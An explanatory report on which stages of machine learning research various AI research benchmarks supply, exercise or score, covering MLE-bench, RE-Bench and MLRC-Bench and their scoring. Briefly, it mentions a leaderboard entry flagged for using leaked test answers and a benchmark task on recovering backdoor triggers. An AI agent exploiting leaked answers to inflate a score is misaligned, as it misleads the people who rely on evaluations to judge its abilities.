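# Which stages of machine learning research do AI research benchmarks test?

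## The stages of machine learning research and how to tell which ones a benchmark tests

An AI research benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, that measures how well an AI system does the work of a machine learning researcher. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers work mostly on computers, where they write code, train models, compare results and publish papers, so testing this work doesn't require a laboratory. Some tasks require the system to get a better score on a given dataset, while others require it to reproduce a published result or write a whole paper. To interpret a score, readers need to know which parts of the research the system did and which parts the task's designers had already done.

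The benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a code editor and a command line, over many steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent autonomous only if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. For example, *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses a scaffold called MLAB for its main experiments. With MLAB, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting (opening files, editing them, running Python scripts) for at most 50 steps and five hours per attempt on most tasks.

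A benchmark result measures a model and its scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score substantially. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 under five scaffolds on one research project, and the overall scores ranged from 21.4 to 45.0 out of 100. The lowest-scoring scaffold failed at the same point in both of its runs, first because of a missing software import and then because it had misidentified the dataset.

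### Nine stages and one project

An invented project can illustrate the stages. A researcher maintains a program that identifies bird species from sound recordings. The program is weak on rare species, too demanding to run on cheap field recorders, and unreliable in rain. She decides to work on the rain problem because wet weather spoils weeks of recordings a year and none of her colleagues can explain why. This stage is *problem selection*, which means deciding which question is worth working on.

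"Unreliable in rain" is still too vague to investigate. Rain may drown out the calls, or the program may have been trained on too few rainy recordings. She decides to accept the second explanation if training on rainy recordings recovers at least half of the accuracy lost in wet weather, counting only recordings in which a human listener can still hear the bird. This is *problem framing*, which means turning a chosen question into one that can be investigated and deciding what would count as an answer.

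In her *literature review*, she finds techniques that speech-recognition engineers use against background noise, but no earlier answer to her question. In *method ideation*, which means proposing a technique for a problem that has already been set, she proposes mixing recorded rain into the training clips at a loudness matched to each call. In *experiment design*, she picks two programs for comparison (the original, and one trained with plain static instead of rain), sets aside the recordings from two field stations for testing, and plans five training runs for each of these programs and her own. *Implementation* is writing the mixing code, and *execution* is completing the fifteen runs, including restarting the two that crash. In *analysis*, she finds that her method recovers 60% of the lost accuracy, nearly all of it among high-pitched species, so her explanation holds for those species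 but the loss among low-pitched ones remains unexplained. *Reporting* is writing the paper and stating that limit.

Few real projects go through the stages in order. The tasks in *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) were built from recorded sessions between researchers and agents, and the paper describes people who go back to the literature after an experiment or add experiments while writing the paper. The nine stages are kinds of work, and a project can include any of them more than once.

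### Three published divisions of the same work

Nine is a choice. Other authors cut the workflow into four, seven or eight pieces, and the cuts fall in different places.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues name four stages. Problem identification means recognising gaps in existing methods, method proposal means introducing a new approach, experiment design means choosing datasets, baselines and metrics, and code implementation means turning the method into a working program. There is no separate stage for running the experiments, interpreting them or writing them up. Because problem identification is its own stage, a table comparing benchmarks by stage can show when one doesn't test it, and the appendix's table leaves that cell empty for MLRC-Bench itself.

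*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for every part of academic work, divides research into eight stages: idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, tables and figures, paper writing, peer review, rebuttal and revision, and dissemination. Three of these come after the first manuscript is finished, but hypotheses, research questions and experimental directions all fall under idea generation, and writing code, running it and analysing the results all fall under coding and experiments. As a result, the survey groups together benchmarks that differ greatly in how much of the research the agent does. The 20 it lists under coding and experiments include MLE-bench, whose tasks are competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and MLR-Bench, in which the agent proposes its own idea and writes a full paper.

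Lin and colleagues divide research into seven stages: survey, design, data and environment, code, execution, analysis and writing. They divide these further into 33 kinds of request and 207 finer ones, with the early work spread across several stages. The survey stage covers both literature review and "problem definition", which includes generating candidate research questions and judging their novelty and feasibility, so a reader can't tell from an agent's survey score alone whether the agent was proposing questions or checking citations. Evaluation metrics and acceptance criteria belong to design, while deriving a research method or designing an algorithm counts as code.

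| Stage used here | Zhang and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Problem identification | Idea generation | Survey, in part |
| Problem framing | Not named; metrics fall under experiment design | Idea generation | Survey and design |
| Literature review | None | Literature review | Survey |
| Method ideation | Method proposal | Idea generation | Code |
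| Experiment design | Experiment design | Idea generation, in part | Design |
| Implementation | Code implementation | Coding and experiments | Code |
| Execution | None | Coding and experiments | Execution |
| Analysis | None | Coding and experiments | Analysis |
| Reporting | None | Tables and figures; paper writing | Writing |

A list of research stages can show that a benchmark skips a stage only if the list includes that stage. Jiang and colleagues also count seven stages, from literature review to paper writing, and present their benchmark as a test on an entire research project. The agent receives the research problem and its core idea in a brief, labeled S0, that comes before the first stage. The paper discloses this, but a reader who checks the seven stages for a gap will not find one, because choosing the problem is not among them.

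### Selection, framing and ideation

Much of the confusion comes from the word "ideation", which writers use for choosing a question, sharpening it and inventing a method to answer it. Ding and colleagues partly separate these meanings by giving ideation and hypothesis generation their own rows in a ten-stage scheme. They record who selects the problem separately, under "initiative", one of five axes on which they rate a system's autonomy. That makes some sense, since selection is partly a matter of who is in charge, but it means that every stage in the table can be filled in even when a human picked every problem.

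The three stages are easiest to tell apart by how they go wrong. If the bird researcher had picked a fault that spoils two recordings a year, selection would have failed, because nobody would have cared even if she had solved it perfectly. If she had studied rain but measured accuracy over all recordings, only a few of which are wet, framing would have failed, because her experiment could not have answered her question, even though the question was good. If mixing in rain had not helped, the method would have failed, but someone else could still use her question and test.

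Framing also overlaps with experiment design. In this report, framing means deciding what would count as an answer, and design means deciding how to obtain it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests some design but little framing. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each supplied a direction for following up one of their own papers and the conditions a successful follow-up must meet, so the problem is already chosen and mostly framed when the agent receives it. Some directions ask for an improvement on a set measure, such as reconstructing functions faster than existing methods do. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In the exploratory ones, the agent does a real share of the design, because it has to work out which experiment would answer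 the question before it runs anything.

### Supplied, exercised or scored

For any benchmark, one can ask whether the task supplies, exercises or scores each of the nine stages.

- **Supplied**: the task gives the agent the outcome of the stage.
- **Exercised**: the agent must do the stage itself, but the work affects the score only through the final result.
- **Scored**: the benchmark grades the agent's work at that stage in its own right, for example against a rubric, which is a list or tree of criteria.

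This working rule is specific to this reference and is not a standard in the field. It is needed because the published comparison tables mark different things. In Zhang and colleagues' table, a tick means that the tasks require a capability, while Jiang and colleagues mark whether a benchmark evaluates a stage explicitly, partially or not at all. A benchmark can require good experiment design without evaluating it, so the two tables can mark the same benchmark differently without either being wrong.

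If a task provides part of a stage and requires the agent to do the rest, the coding names both parts. A stage that the task neither provides nor requires gets a dash. The coding describes the task, not what an agent chooses to do. For example, a programming exercise does not test literature review just because an agent reads ten papers unasked.

In one invented task, an agent must raise the accuracy of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on a given test set. The agent receives training data and a working program, and its score is the classifier's final accuracy.

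| Stage | Coding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Someone else decided that this accuracy is worth raising |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Accuracy on this test set is what counts as an answer |
| Literature review | – | The agent may read papers, but the task does not call for it |
| Method ideation | Exercised | The agent must find a change that helps, though a standard trick may do |
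| Experiment design | Mostly supplied, partly exercised | Data, measure and starting point are fixed; the agent picks which variants to try |
| Implementation | Exercised | The agent writes the code |
| Execution | Exercised | The agent runs the training |
| Analysis | Exercised | The agent reads its results to decide what to try next, but owes nobody a conclusion |
| Reporting | – | The output is a program or a file of predictions |

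This task is well-specified because its question, data and measure of success are all fixed in advance. The table doesn't label any stage "scored" because accuracy measures only the end product.

Small changes to the instructions change how the stages are coded. If the agent must also explain in writing where the improvement came from, and a rubric covers both the reasoning and the write-up, analysis and reporting count as scored. If the agent is told only to make the classifier more useful to the people who run it, the agent has to decide what "useful" means, so framing counts as exercised.

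### What an end score hides

Suppose a task requires success at each of four stages, and an agent completes 41% of such tasks. The agent might succeed at each stage 80% of the time, independently, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Or it might always succeed at three stages and succeed at the fourth only 41% of the time. The overall score doesn't show whether the agent needs to improve at every stage or only one.

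Some failures have little to do with the quality of the research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) diagnoses agents' failures stage by stage using an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge's instructions distinguish a poor result from a missing score caused by an infrastructure outage, and from a malformed decision file. They also list a common case in which the agent correctly computes a plausible quantity that is not the one the benchmark scores. Apparent successes can also be misleading. In one comparison by Lin and colleagues, two agents each got the same stalled training run going again, but one repair passed all 20 checks and the other passed 16, having altered parts of the method it was supposed to preserve.

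The more stages an agent carries out, the harder it is to tell which ones went wrong. Lee and colleagues note that when a system chooses its own research question, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. This is one reason to have a scientist supply the research direction.

Another way to find which stage is responsible for a low score is to change what the task supplies and see whether the score changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for method ideation, using tasks from research competitions and a scale where 0 is the starting program and 100 is the best human entry. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 5.4 when it had to find its own ideas and 3.5 when it received ideas from leading papers and competitors. The lower average is limited evidence that the model's ideas were not what held it back, because it covers seven tasks and hides large changes in both directions.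 The score on rainfall prediction fell from 47.5 to 12.3, while the score on machine unlearning, which means making a model forget some of its training data, rose from −18.0 to 6.8. Human ideas did help in a separate analysis that counted how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. The safest reading is that the original 5.4 reflected both the quality of the model's ideas and its ability to build them, and that the score alone could not show how much each contributed.

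Grading each stage of a full project separately doesn't fully isolate an agent's skill at that stage, because mistakes carry over from earlier stages. Jiang and colleagues ran three agents once through the whole project and once stage by stage, with each stage starting from inputs derived from the published paper. Those inputs raised the agents' scores for experimental execution by 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points out of 100, so a good part of the apparent weakness in execution came from earlier stages. The comparison covers very few tasks, with two runs per agent, so the sizes of the gains are rough, but all three agents improved.

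How a benchmark labels the stages also affects which stage looks weakest. Jiang and colleagues found that every system they tested on ResearchFlow-Eval did worse at execution than at design and planning. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a research question from a published study and checks whether they rediscover its main finding, traces most failures to planning and forming conclusions, and fewer to implementation and execution. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because half of ResearchFlow-Eval's execution score depends on whether the evidence supports the required claims and how far each claim has been carried, which others might well call analysis.

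Scores on separate stages do not show whether an agent can complete a whole project. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark that tests three stages on separately built tasks, cautions that doing well on all three does not estimate the chance of completing them in sequence. An agent working through the stages in sequence has to build on its own earlier work.

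## MLAgentBench and MLE-bench: raising a score on a given dataset

Some of the first benchmarks for research agents closely resemble the invented classifier task above. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, MLAgentBench. OpenAI released the larger MLE-bench in 2024, and agent developers still use it.

### MLAgentBench: beating a starter program

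Each of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench gives the agent a folder with a task description, data and a simple working program. The agent can read and write files, run code and inspect the output. It may change the program's data preparation, type of model and training method, but it can't see the evaluation script. The tasks range from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, to BabyLM, a research challenge in training language models on a small amount of text.

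MLAgentBench counts a run as a success if its final result beats the starter program's average performance by more than 10%, according to the project documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *MLAgentBench* page. In 2023, an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90% of runs on some older datasets and in none on BabyLM. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) found in *MLAgentBench* that the best agent by then, which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. Its success rate ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on recent competitions that may have appeared after the model was trained.

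These results are out of date, but the pattern still matters. People have published solutions to the older datasets for years, so a high score on them could reflect general skill or familiarity with the answer. The difficulty of meeting the 10% improvement threshold also depends on how good the starter program was, and meeting it doesn't show how well a person would have done.

### How a Kaggle competition becomes a task

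*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead compares agents with people. Its tasks come from Kaggle, where an organiser publishes a dataset and a measure, and teams compete for the best score. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions, removed the community-run ones, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and manually screened the remaining 586 down to 75.

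At least two machine learning engineers screened each competition in MLE-bench's final set. They required a metric they could compute locally and a description clear enough that competitors would not need the discussion forum to resolve major ambiguities. The second requirement makes the benchmark fair to agents, but it also excludes competitions in which the agent would have to define part of the problem.

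Each MLE-bench task consists of a Kaggle competition's description, its dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the final leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so in many cases MLE-bench makes a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%. The agent has 24 hours, one graphics processor (GPU) and no starter program. It must submit a CSV file (a plain-text table) of its predictions for the test set. The predictions must come from a model the agent built, and the rules forbid looking up other people's solutions.

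The grading code scores the file and finds where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. It then applies Kaggle's thresholds for medals, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
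| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, for example, the best 14 get gold and the best 200 get at least bronze. MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, so a bronze in a small competition, which requires beating only about 60% of the field, counts as much as a gold in a large one.

### One competition, stage by stage

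Chan and colleagues print the full description of one task, a 2019 competition called champs-scalar-coupling. Researchers at four British universities organised it because they wanted to predict scalar coupling, the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Chemists use scalar coupling to work out a molecule's structure. Quantum mechanics can give accurate values, but the calculation takes days or weeks per molecule. The organisers had therefore already chosen the problem of finding a faster way to get these values.

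They had framed it as well. The description lists the atom pairs to predict and defines the score as

score = (1/T) Σₜ log(MAEₜ)

where T is the number of coupling types and MAEₜ is the average size of the error for type t. Lower is better. Because of the logarithm, a 1% reduction in error is worth the same for every type. A plain average would have given more weight to the types with the largest errors, so the formula reflects a judgement about what a useful answer is. The agent doesn't have to make that judgement.

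The agent's own work starts with choosing a method. It has the positions of the atoms and millions of known coupling values, and it must decide what kind of model to train and which features to compute. The training molecules also come with data that the test molecules lack, such as the electric charge on each atom, so the agent must work out whether it can use that data.

The agent then has to design its own experiments. Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on part of the test set. MLE-bench has a server that checks whether the agent's file is valid but doesn't give it a score, so the agent needs to hold back some training data to compare its models. No molecule appears in both the training and the test data, so the agent should divide its own data by molecule too. If it divides by atom pair instead, it will test its models on molecules they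 were trained on and probably overestimate how well they work.

After that the agent writes the code, trains the models, reads the results and tries again. It may also have to notice a fault in the materials. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository lists an error in this task, where a file of molecular structures lacks the test molecules. The grader does not assess any of this work, so an agent with a careless validation split and a lucky choice of model can outscore a careful agent.

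The MLE-bench task ends with the CSV file, but the organisers of the original competition also invited the top teams to explain their models and help write a research paper.

The table codes both benchmarks by the rule set out earlier.

| Stage | MLAgentBench | MLE-bench, in the scalar-coupling task |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied: chemists want faster predictions |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied: the atom pairs and the error formula |
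| Literature review | – | – |
| Method ideation | Exercised | Exercised: choice of model and features |
| Experiment design | Mostly supplied, partly exercised | Partly supplied, partly exercised: the test is fixed, but the agent plans its own validation |
| Implementation | Exercised, from a starter program | Exercised, from nothing |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised |
| Analysis | Exercised | Exercised: results guide the next attempt |
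| Reporting | – | – |

As with the invented classifier, neither benchmark scores any stage in its own right.

One experiment in MLE-bench hints that the supplied stages matter little to an agent's score. To check whether GPT-4o was recalling solutions to familiar competitions, MLE-bench rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise and cut everything that wasn't strictly necessary. The rewritten scalar-coupling task doesn't mention drug design, the universities or why anyone wants the predictions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This suggests that GPT-4o could do without the reasons behind a problem, though a stronger agent might make more use of them.

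### From 16.9% to 76.0%

In 2024, the best agent on MLE-bench combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions that keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly debugs or improves them. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted.

Some early failures had little to do with machine learning. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of MLE-bench competitions with the AIDE scaffold but only 0.8% with MLAB, the scaffold from MLAgentBench. MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. Agents also ran out of memory or submitted invalid files, often without using the validity checker.

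By late 2026 the best score was more than four times as high. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the 75 competitions with a 48-hour limit, and in 70.7% with the standard 24 hours, which equals the best earlier result. Every submission was valid, compared with 82.8% for o1-preview, and 84.0% beat the median human team, compared with 29.4% for o1-preview. Each of the two new medal rates comes from a single run on a faster GPU than the original one, so small differences between the leading systems don't mean much. *Praxist* (2026) avoids this problem by running all the systems it compares on the same hardware and keeping the results apart from the public leaderboard.

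That leaderboard includes a higher figure, 77.8%, for a system named Disarray. OpenAI marks the entry for "known leakage", a label for agents whose developers disclose the use of leaked test answers. Several tasks contain such leaks. In one about requests for free pizza, a field with the giver's username reveals whether the request succeeded.

Some of the improvement comes from scaffolds. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easiest competitions when it started with no stored skills, and in 77.3% after several rounds of storing skills for reuse.

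The remaining failures also differ from those of 2024. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a system that won at least one medal across three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%), 35 of them within the first four hours. Its average for a single run was 70.2%, so the extra runs added very little. ScienceFlow failed at mostly the same competitions each time, whereas o1-preview failed at many that it could win on another attempt.

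### Known methods and clear questions

Chan and colleagues found that agents did well on competitions that "can be solved with well-known approaches" but struggled to debug their work and recover from mistakes. The second finding is now outdated, but the first still fits the evidence. Chen and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on the 22 easiest competitions, looking at each agent's first complete solution, before it had used any scores to improve it. An agent that went straight to coding won medals with 12.1% of these solutions, and one that first searched for relevant methods won medals with 28.8%. Pro² Agent, which also diagnoses what makes the task difficult and looks for published techniques to match, reached 57.6%. This suggests that on these competitions, an agent can win a medal more than half the time by picking suitable known techniques at the start.

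Diagnosis is a real research skill, and the benchmark deserves credit for rewarding it. But the problems that Pro² Agent (short for "problem probing") looks for are obstacles to a good score on an assigned task, such as running out of memory, and the system never has to decide whether the task is worth doing.

*MLE-bench* acknowledges in its limitations section that it favours competitions with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and clear measures to optimise. It adds that real AI research may start without a clear problem statement, and that working out the right data and measure is part of the job. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) objects that Kaggle-style tasks emphasise engineering over fundamental research problems, and that without starter code, a sound idea can fail because of a programming mistake. Zhang and colleagues designed MLRC-Bench to test for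 new methods, which winning a Kaggle medal doesn't require.

### Why use competitions at all?

Despite these limits, MLE-bench has two strengths. The grader computes a number from a file, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge's taste, and an agent can't gain anything by describing weak work persuasively. The benchmark also compares agents with a large number of people who were trying hard to win, which few other tests of research ability can do. Many of the competitions drew over a thousand teams, prizes averaged about $26,000, and when the paper came out only nine people had each won medals in 75 different competitions.

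The comparison between agents and human teams is imperfect. Human teams often had weeks or months, while agents get a day but can use techniques invented after the competition ended. Agents are also scored on new test sets, although MLE-bench checked that known submissions got similar scores on both the new and original sets.

Medals can also be a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the same paper, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9% of submissions) but ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average, partly because more of its submissions were invalid. When a paper reports both medals and percentile rank, the rank is probably the better measure, because it uses the same human leaderboard and loses less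 information.

### What a near-perfect score would mean

If an agent won medals in almost all 75 competitions without using leaked answers, it would be safe to conclude that, given a clear question, a prepared dataset and a fixed measure, it can build a predictive model that competes with those of strong human teams. It would have done so with images, text, sound and tables, and without help when its code failed. This work is a large part of many machine learning jobs. But an agent could earn that score without ever inventing a method or being able to explain why its winning model worked. The score also wouldn't show whether the agent could have come up with the scalar-coupling problem, or noticed that a plain average was the wrong way to measure the error.

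Chan and colleagues wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Pro² Agent now solves about three quarters of it. Chen and colleagues also tested the agent on PostTrainBench, where it must choose training data and a training method to improve small language models. Pro² Agent averaged 30.7, against 51.1 for the versions tuned by the models' own developers. Those developers weren't limited to one GPU for 24 hours, so the gap overstates the difference in skill. Still, the agent did much less well when it had to find the training data itself. Like MLE-bench, PostTrainBench sets the goal and the measure in advance.

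## RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench: inventing a method for a set problem

An agent can win a medal on MLE-bench by picking a suitable known technique. According to Zhang and colleagues, every task in RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench requires the agent to propose a new approach, while only some tasks in MLE-bench do. But in RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench, someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success.

### RE-Bench: beating a human-written solution

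Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues introduced RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes it as seven machine learning research tasks that each take a person several hours of engineering. Google DeepMind runs RE-Bench on new models to check how close they are to automating the work of Google's own AI researchers.

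In one task, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent has to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The original script takes 300 seconds to run, and a human reference solution takes 94 seconds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time to 47 seconds. The agent has to work out what makes the script slow and find ways to speed it up, but it doesn't have to decide whether the script is worth speeding up.

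In another task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score, so it can't try many things and keep whatever scores best. It has to judge from its own results which answer to submit, so the task depends more on analysis.

Google DeepMind leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. One is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions, and the other is to build a scaffold for programming contests in Rust. Zhang and colleagues object that the range of tasks is narrow, since they count six of the seven as related to language modelling. The objection is fair if the benchmark is supposed to represent machine learning research in general, but the narrow range matters less to a company that wants to know whether its language model could speed up the development of the next one.

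RE-Bench's tasks are also expensive to run. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists RE-Bench as needing 640 GB of GPU memory, 8 to 32 hours and about $123, compared with roughly 48 GB, 5 hours and $2 for MLRC-Bench.

### What a score of 1.27 means

Google DeepMind normalises RE-Bench scores against a human-written solution, so a score of 1 matches that solution. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, compares its scoring to RE-Bench's. OWE-Bench places an agent's result on a scale from 0, for a baseline, to 1, for an estimate of the best result that current technology allows. *OWE-Bench* cautions that these scores "are not percentages of human capability". The same caution applies to RE-Bench, because an agent can match a person's solution to one task without matching that person's ability.

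Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, averaged 1.04. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode for extended reasoning, averaged 1.27 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer models, so 1.27 is probably no longer the best score.

An average can be above 1 despite weak results on some tasks, since a very high score on one task offsets a low score on another. The average also depends on how each task converts results into scores. Google DeepMind describes the 47-second script as scoring double the human reference, which fits a score based on the ratio of the two times (94 ÷ 47 = 2). If the score were based on seconds saved, the same result would score (300 − 47) ÷ (300 − 94) ≈ 1.23.

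The time limits make the human comparison harder to interpret. Google DeepMind gives each agent 32 hours per task, split into sixteen two-hour attempts, and counts the best one. To get a steadier estimate, it runs each task 24 times, repeatedly draws samples of 16 runs and records the best score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it uses the average instead, because the agent can't tell which attempt was best. Separate attempts help the agent, since it needs only one lucky one, but they don't test whether it could learn from early failures and build on them, as a person would with 32 hours.

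Google DeepMind concluded that both models were below its alert threshold, the score at which it would look more closely at whether a model can automate AI research. The threshold must be well above the human reference solutions, because the company described Gemini 3 Pro's result as "substantially below" it. The company explains in its report that RE-Bench covers a "narrow subset" of what AI researchers do, so a model with low scores is unlikely to accelerate AI progress much. An agent that can't solve a few well-specified research problems probably can't do the whole job, but one that solves them all may still be unable to choose a problem worth solving. High scores on RE-Bench therefore don't establish that a model can automate research, and as scores rise, the benchmark becomes less useful for ruling that out.

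### MLRC-Bench: seven conference competitions

Researchers often run competitions at conferences on problems that their field hasn't solved. MLRC-Bench turns seven of these competitions into tasks for agents. The conferences include NeurIPS (machine learning), ECCV (computer vision) and KDD (data mining).

| Competition | Venue | What the agent must find |
|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | NeurIPS 2024 | A way to combine specialised language models into one with broad skills |
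| Backdoor trigger recovery | NeurIPS 2024 | A way to recover the hidden phrases that make a model write malicious code |
| Temporal action localisation | ECCV 2024 workshop | A way to locate and label actions in videos |
| Rainfall prediction | NeurIPS 2023 | A way to predict detailed rainfall from coarser satellite images |
| Machine unlearning | NeurIPS 2023 | A way to remove the influence of some training data from a model |
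| Next product recommendation | KDD Cup 2023 | A way to predict which product a shopper will look at next |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | NeurIPS 2022 | A way to learn new image categories from a few examples |

Zhang and colleagues chose competitions by three criteria. A task had to need a new method, so they rejected problems that an agent could solve by trying every combination of settings. It had to be too hard to solve with a standard algorithm or a better prompt. Its starter code, data and evaluation procedure had to be public. They also excluded some competitions because the judging was qualitative. Excluding them makes automatic grading possible, but it removes competitions where part of the difficulty is deciding what a good answer looks like. MLE-bench's screening has a similar effect.

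In the machine unlearning task, the organisers have already defined the problem. If people ask a company to make its model forget their photos, "forget" could mean several things. The organisers decided that the model should behave like one trained from scratch without those photos and stay accurate on the rest, and that the unlearning should finish within a time limit. This is different from making the model as wrong as possible about the deleted photos, because the model estimates people's ages, and a model that has never seen a particular face can still often guess the age group. An agent doesn't have to work out this distinction itself, but its method has to respect it to score well.

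### One folder and a hidden test

For each competition, the agent receives a description, a simple baseline method, scripts for training and evaluation, and data already split for development and testing. Some competitions provide no training data. The agent can run the whole experiment with one command. It may edit only the `methods` folder, which holds the code for its method. It can read the evaluation scripts but can't change them, and it can't see the held-out test data during development.

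The system saves a copy of the code after every change. When the agent runs a method on the development data, the system records the score. At the end, it runs the version with the best development score on the hidden test set, which is the competition's original test set where possible. Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues split the development data in two and rerun the top human solution, if available, on the new test portion.

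These arrangements let the agent spend more of its effort on the method. The starter code also reduces the risk, which worried Zou and colleagues, that a programming mistake will make a sound idea fail. But the agent still has to write its own method correctly and fit it into a codebase with many files.

In several MLRC-Bench tasks, the method also has to work on data quite unlike the development data. For machine unlearning, the agent develops its method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that MLAgentBench also uses, but the final test uses photographs of faces. For backdoor recovery, the agent practises on five known triggers and is tested on tens of secret ones. MLRC-Bench requires a program that carries out the method, which is closer to what a researcher would publish than the file of predictions for one test set that MLE-bench requires.

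The table codes one task from each suite, using other authors' descriptions for RE-Bench.

| Stage | RE-Bench, in Optimize LLM Foundry | MLRC-Bench, in machine unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied: privacy rules may require deletion |
| Problem framing | Supplied: a shorter running time | Supplied: the definition of forgetting and the accuracy measure |
| Literature review | – | – |
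| Method ideation | Exercised | Exercised, except when the agent receives a human idea |
| Experiment design | Mostly supplied, partly exercised | Mostly supplied, partly exercised: the agent picks which variants to try |
| Implementation | Exercised, from a working script | Exercised, within one folder |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised |
| Analysis | Exercised | Exercised |
| Reporting | – | – |

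RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench differ from MLE-bench mainly in how difficult method ideation should be. Method ideation is still coded as "exercised" because the score depends only on how well the final program performs. An agent gets the same credit for a new method as for an old one that works equally well. Lin and colleagues likewise list RE-Bench as scored by a task metric.

How much invention the tasks need is open to dispute. Garikaparthi and colleagues classify both suites as machine learning engineering and rate both as only partly open-ended or creative. They also consider MLRC-Bench vulnerable to contamination, meaning that its solutions may be in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk is lower than it looks, because top teams usually have to publish a report but might not publish their code. But a report can still reveal the idea behind a solution, which is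 what the benchmark is supposed to test.

### From a raw result to a normalised score

The seven competitions use different measures, so MLRC-Bench converts each result to a common scale:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

A method that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

On rainfall prediction, GPT-4o's best method scored 100.8% above the baseline, and the top human entry scored 212.0% above it. If the baseline is 1, the agent's result is 2.008 and the human's is 3.120. The normalised score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry that the agent closed, which is 100 × (2.008 − 1) / (3.120 − 1) ≈ 47.5.

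The same percentage improvement over the baseline can produce very different scores on different tasks. Doubling the baseline would score about 24 points in product recommendation, where the winner improved on it by 412.6%, but about 162 in machine unlearning, where the winner improved on it by 61.9%.

A score of 100 on MLRC-Bench means equalling the winner of a competition, whereas a score of 1 on RE-Bench means equalling a reference solution, and a bronze medal on MLE-bench can mean finishing in the top 40%.

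### The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap

In the 2025 tests, the best agent used the MLAB scaffold with gemini-exp-1206, an experimental Google model. It closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baselines and the winners, counting the best of its eight attempts at each task.

That result comes from models that are now far behind the best ones, so it shouldn't be used to estimate what agents can do in late 2026. Newer scores are hard to find. In June 2026, a Stanford database that tabulates Zhang and colleagues' results still listed seven agents on seven tasks, as in the paper. Zhang and colleagues planned to add new competitions and retire old ones as agents improved.

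The average also makes the agent look more inventive than it was. About two thirds of the total came from rainfall prediction, where it scored 43.1. It averaged only 3.7 on the other six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well on rainfall because similar solutions, such as variants of U-Net, a well-known image-processing network, are easy to find online. If they are right, some of the highest scores on a benchmark meant to test new methods came from an existing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the other unusually high score, 39.9 on backdoor recovery, where the baseline did little better than guessing.

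One bad result can distort the average just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last of the five models, with an average of −5.2, because it scored −94.7 on machine unlearning. Without that task, its average would be 9.7, almost level with the leader's 9.9. Seven tasks are too few to rank models this close.

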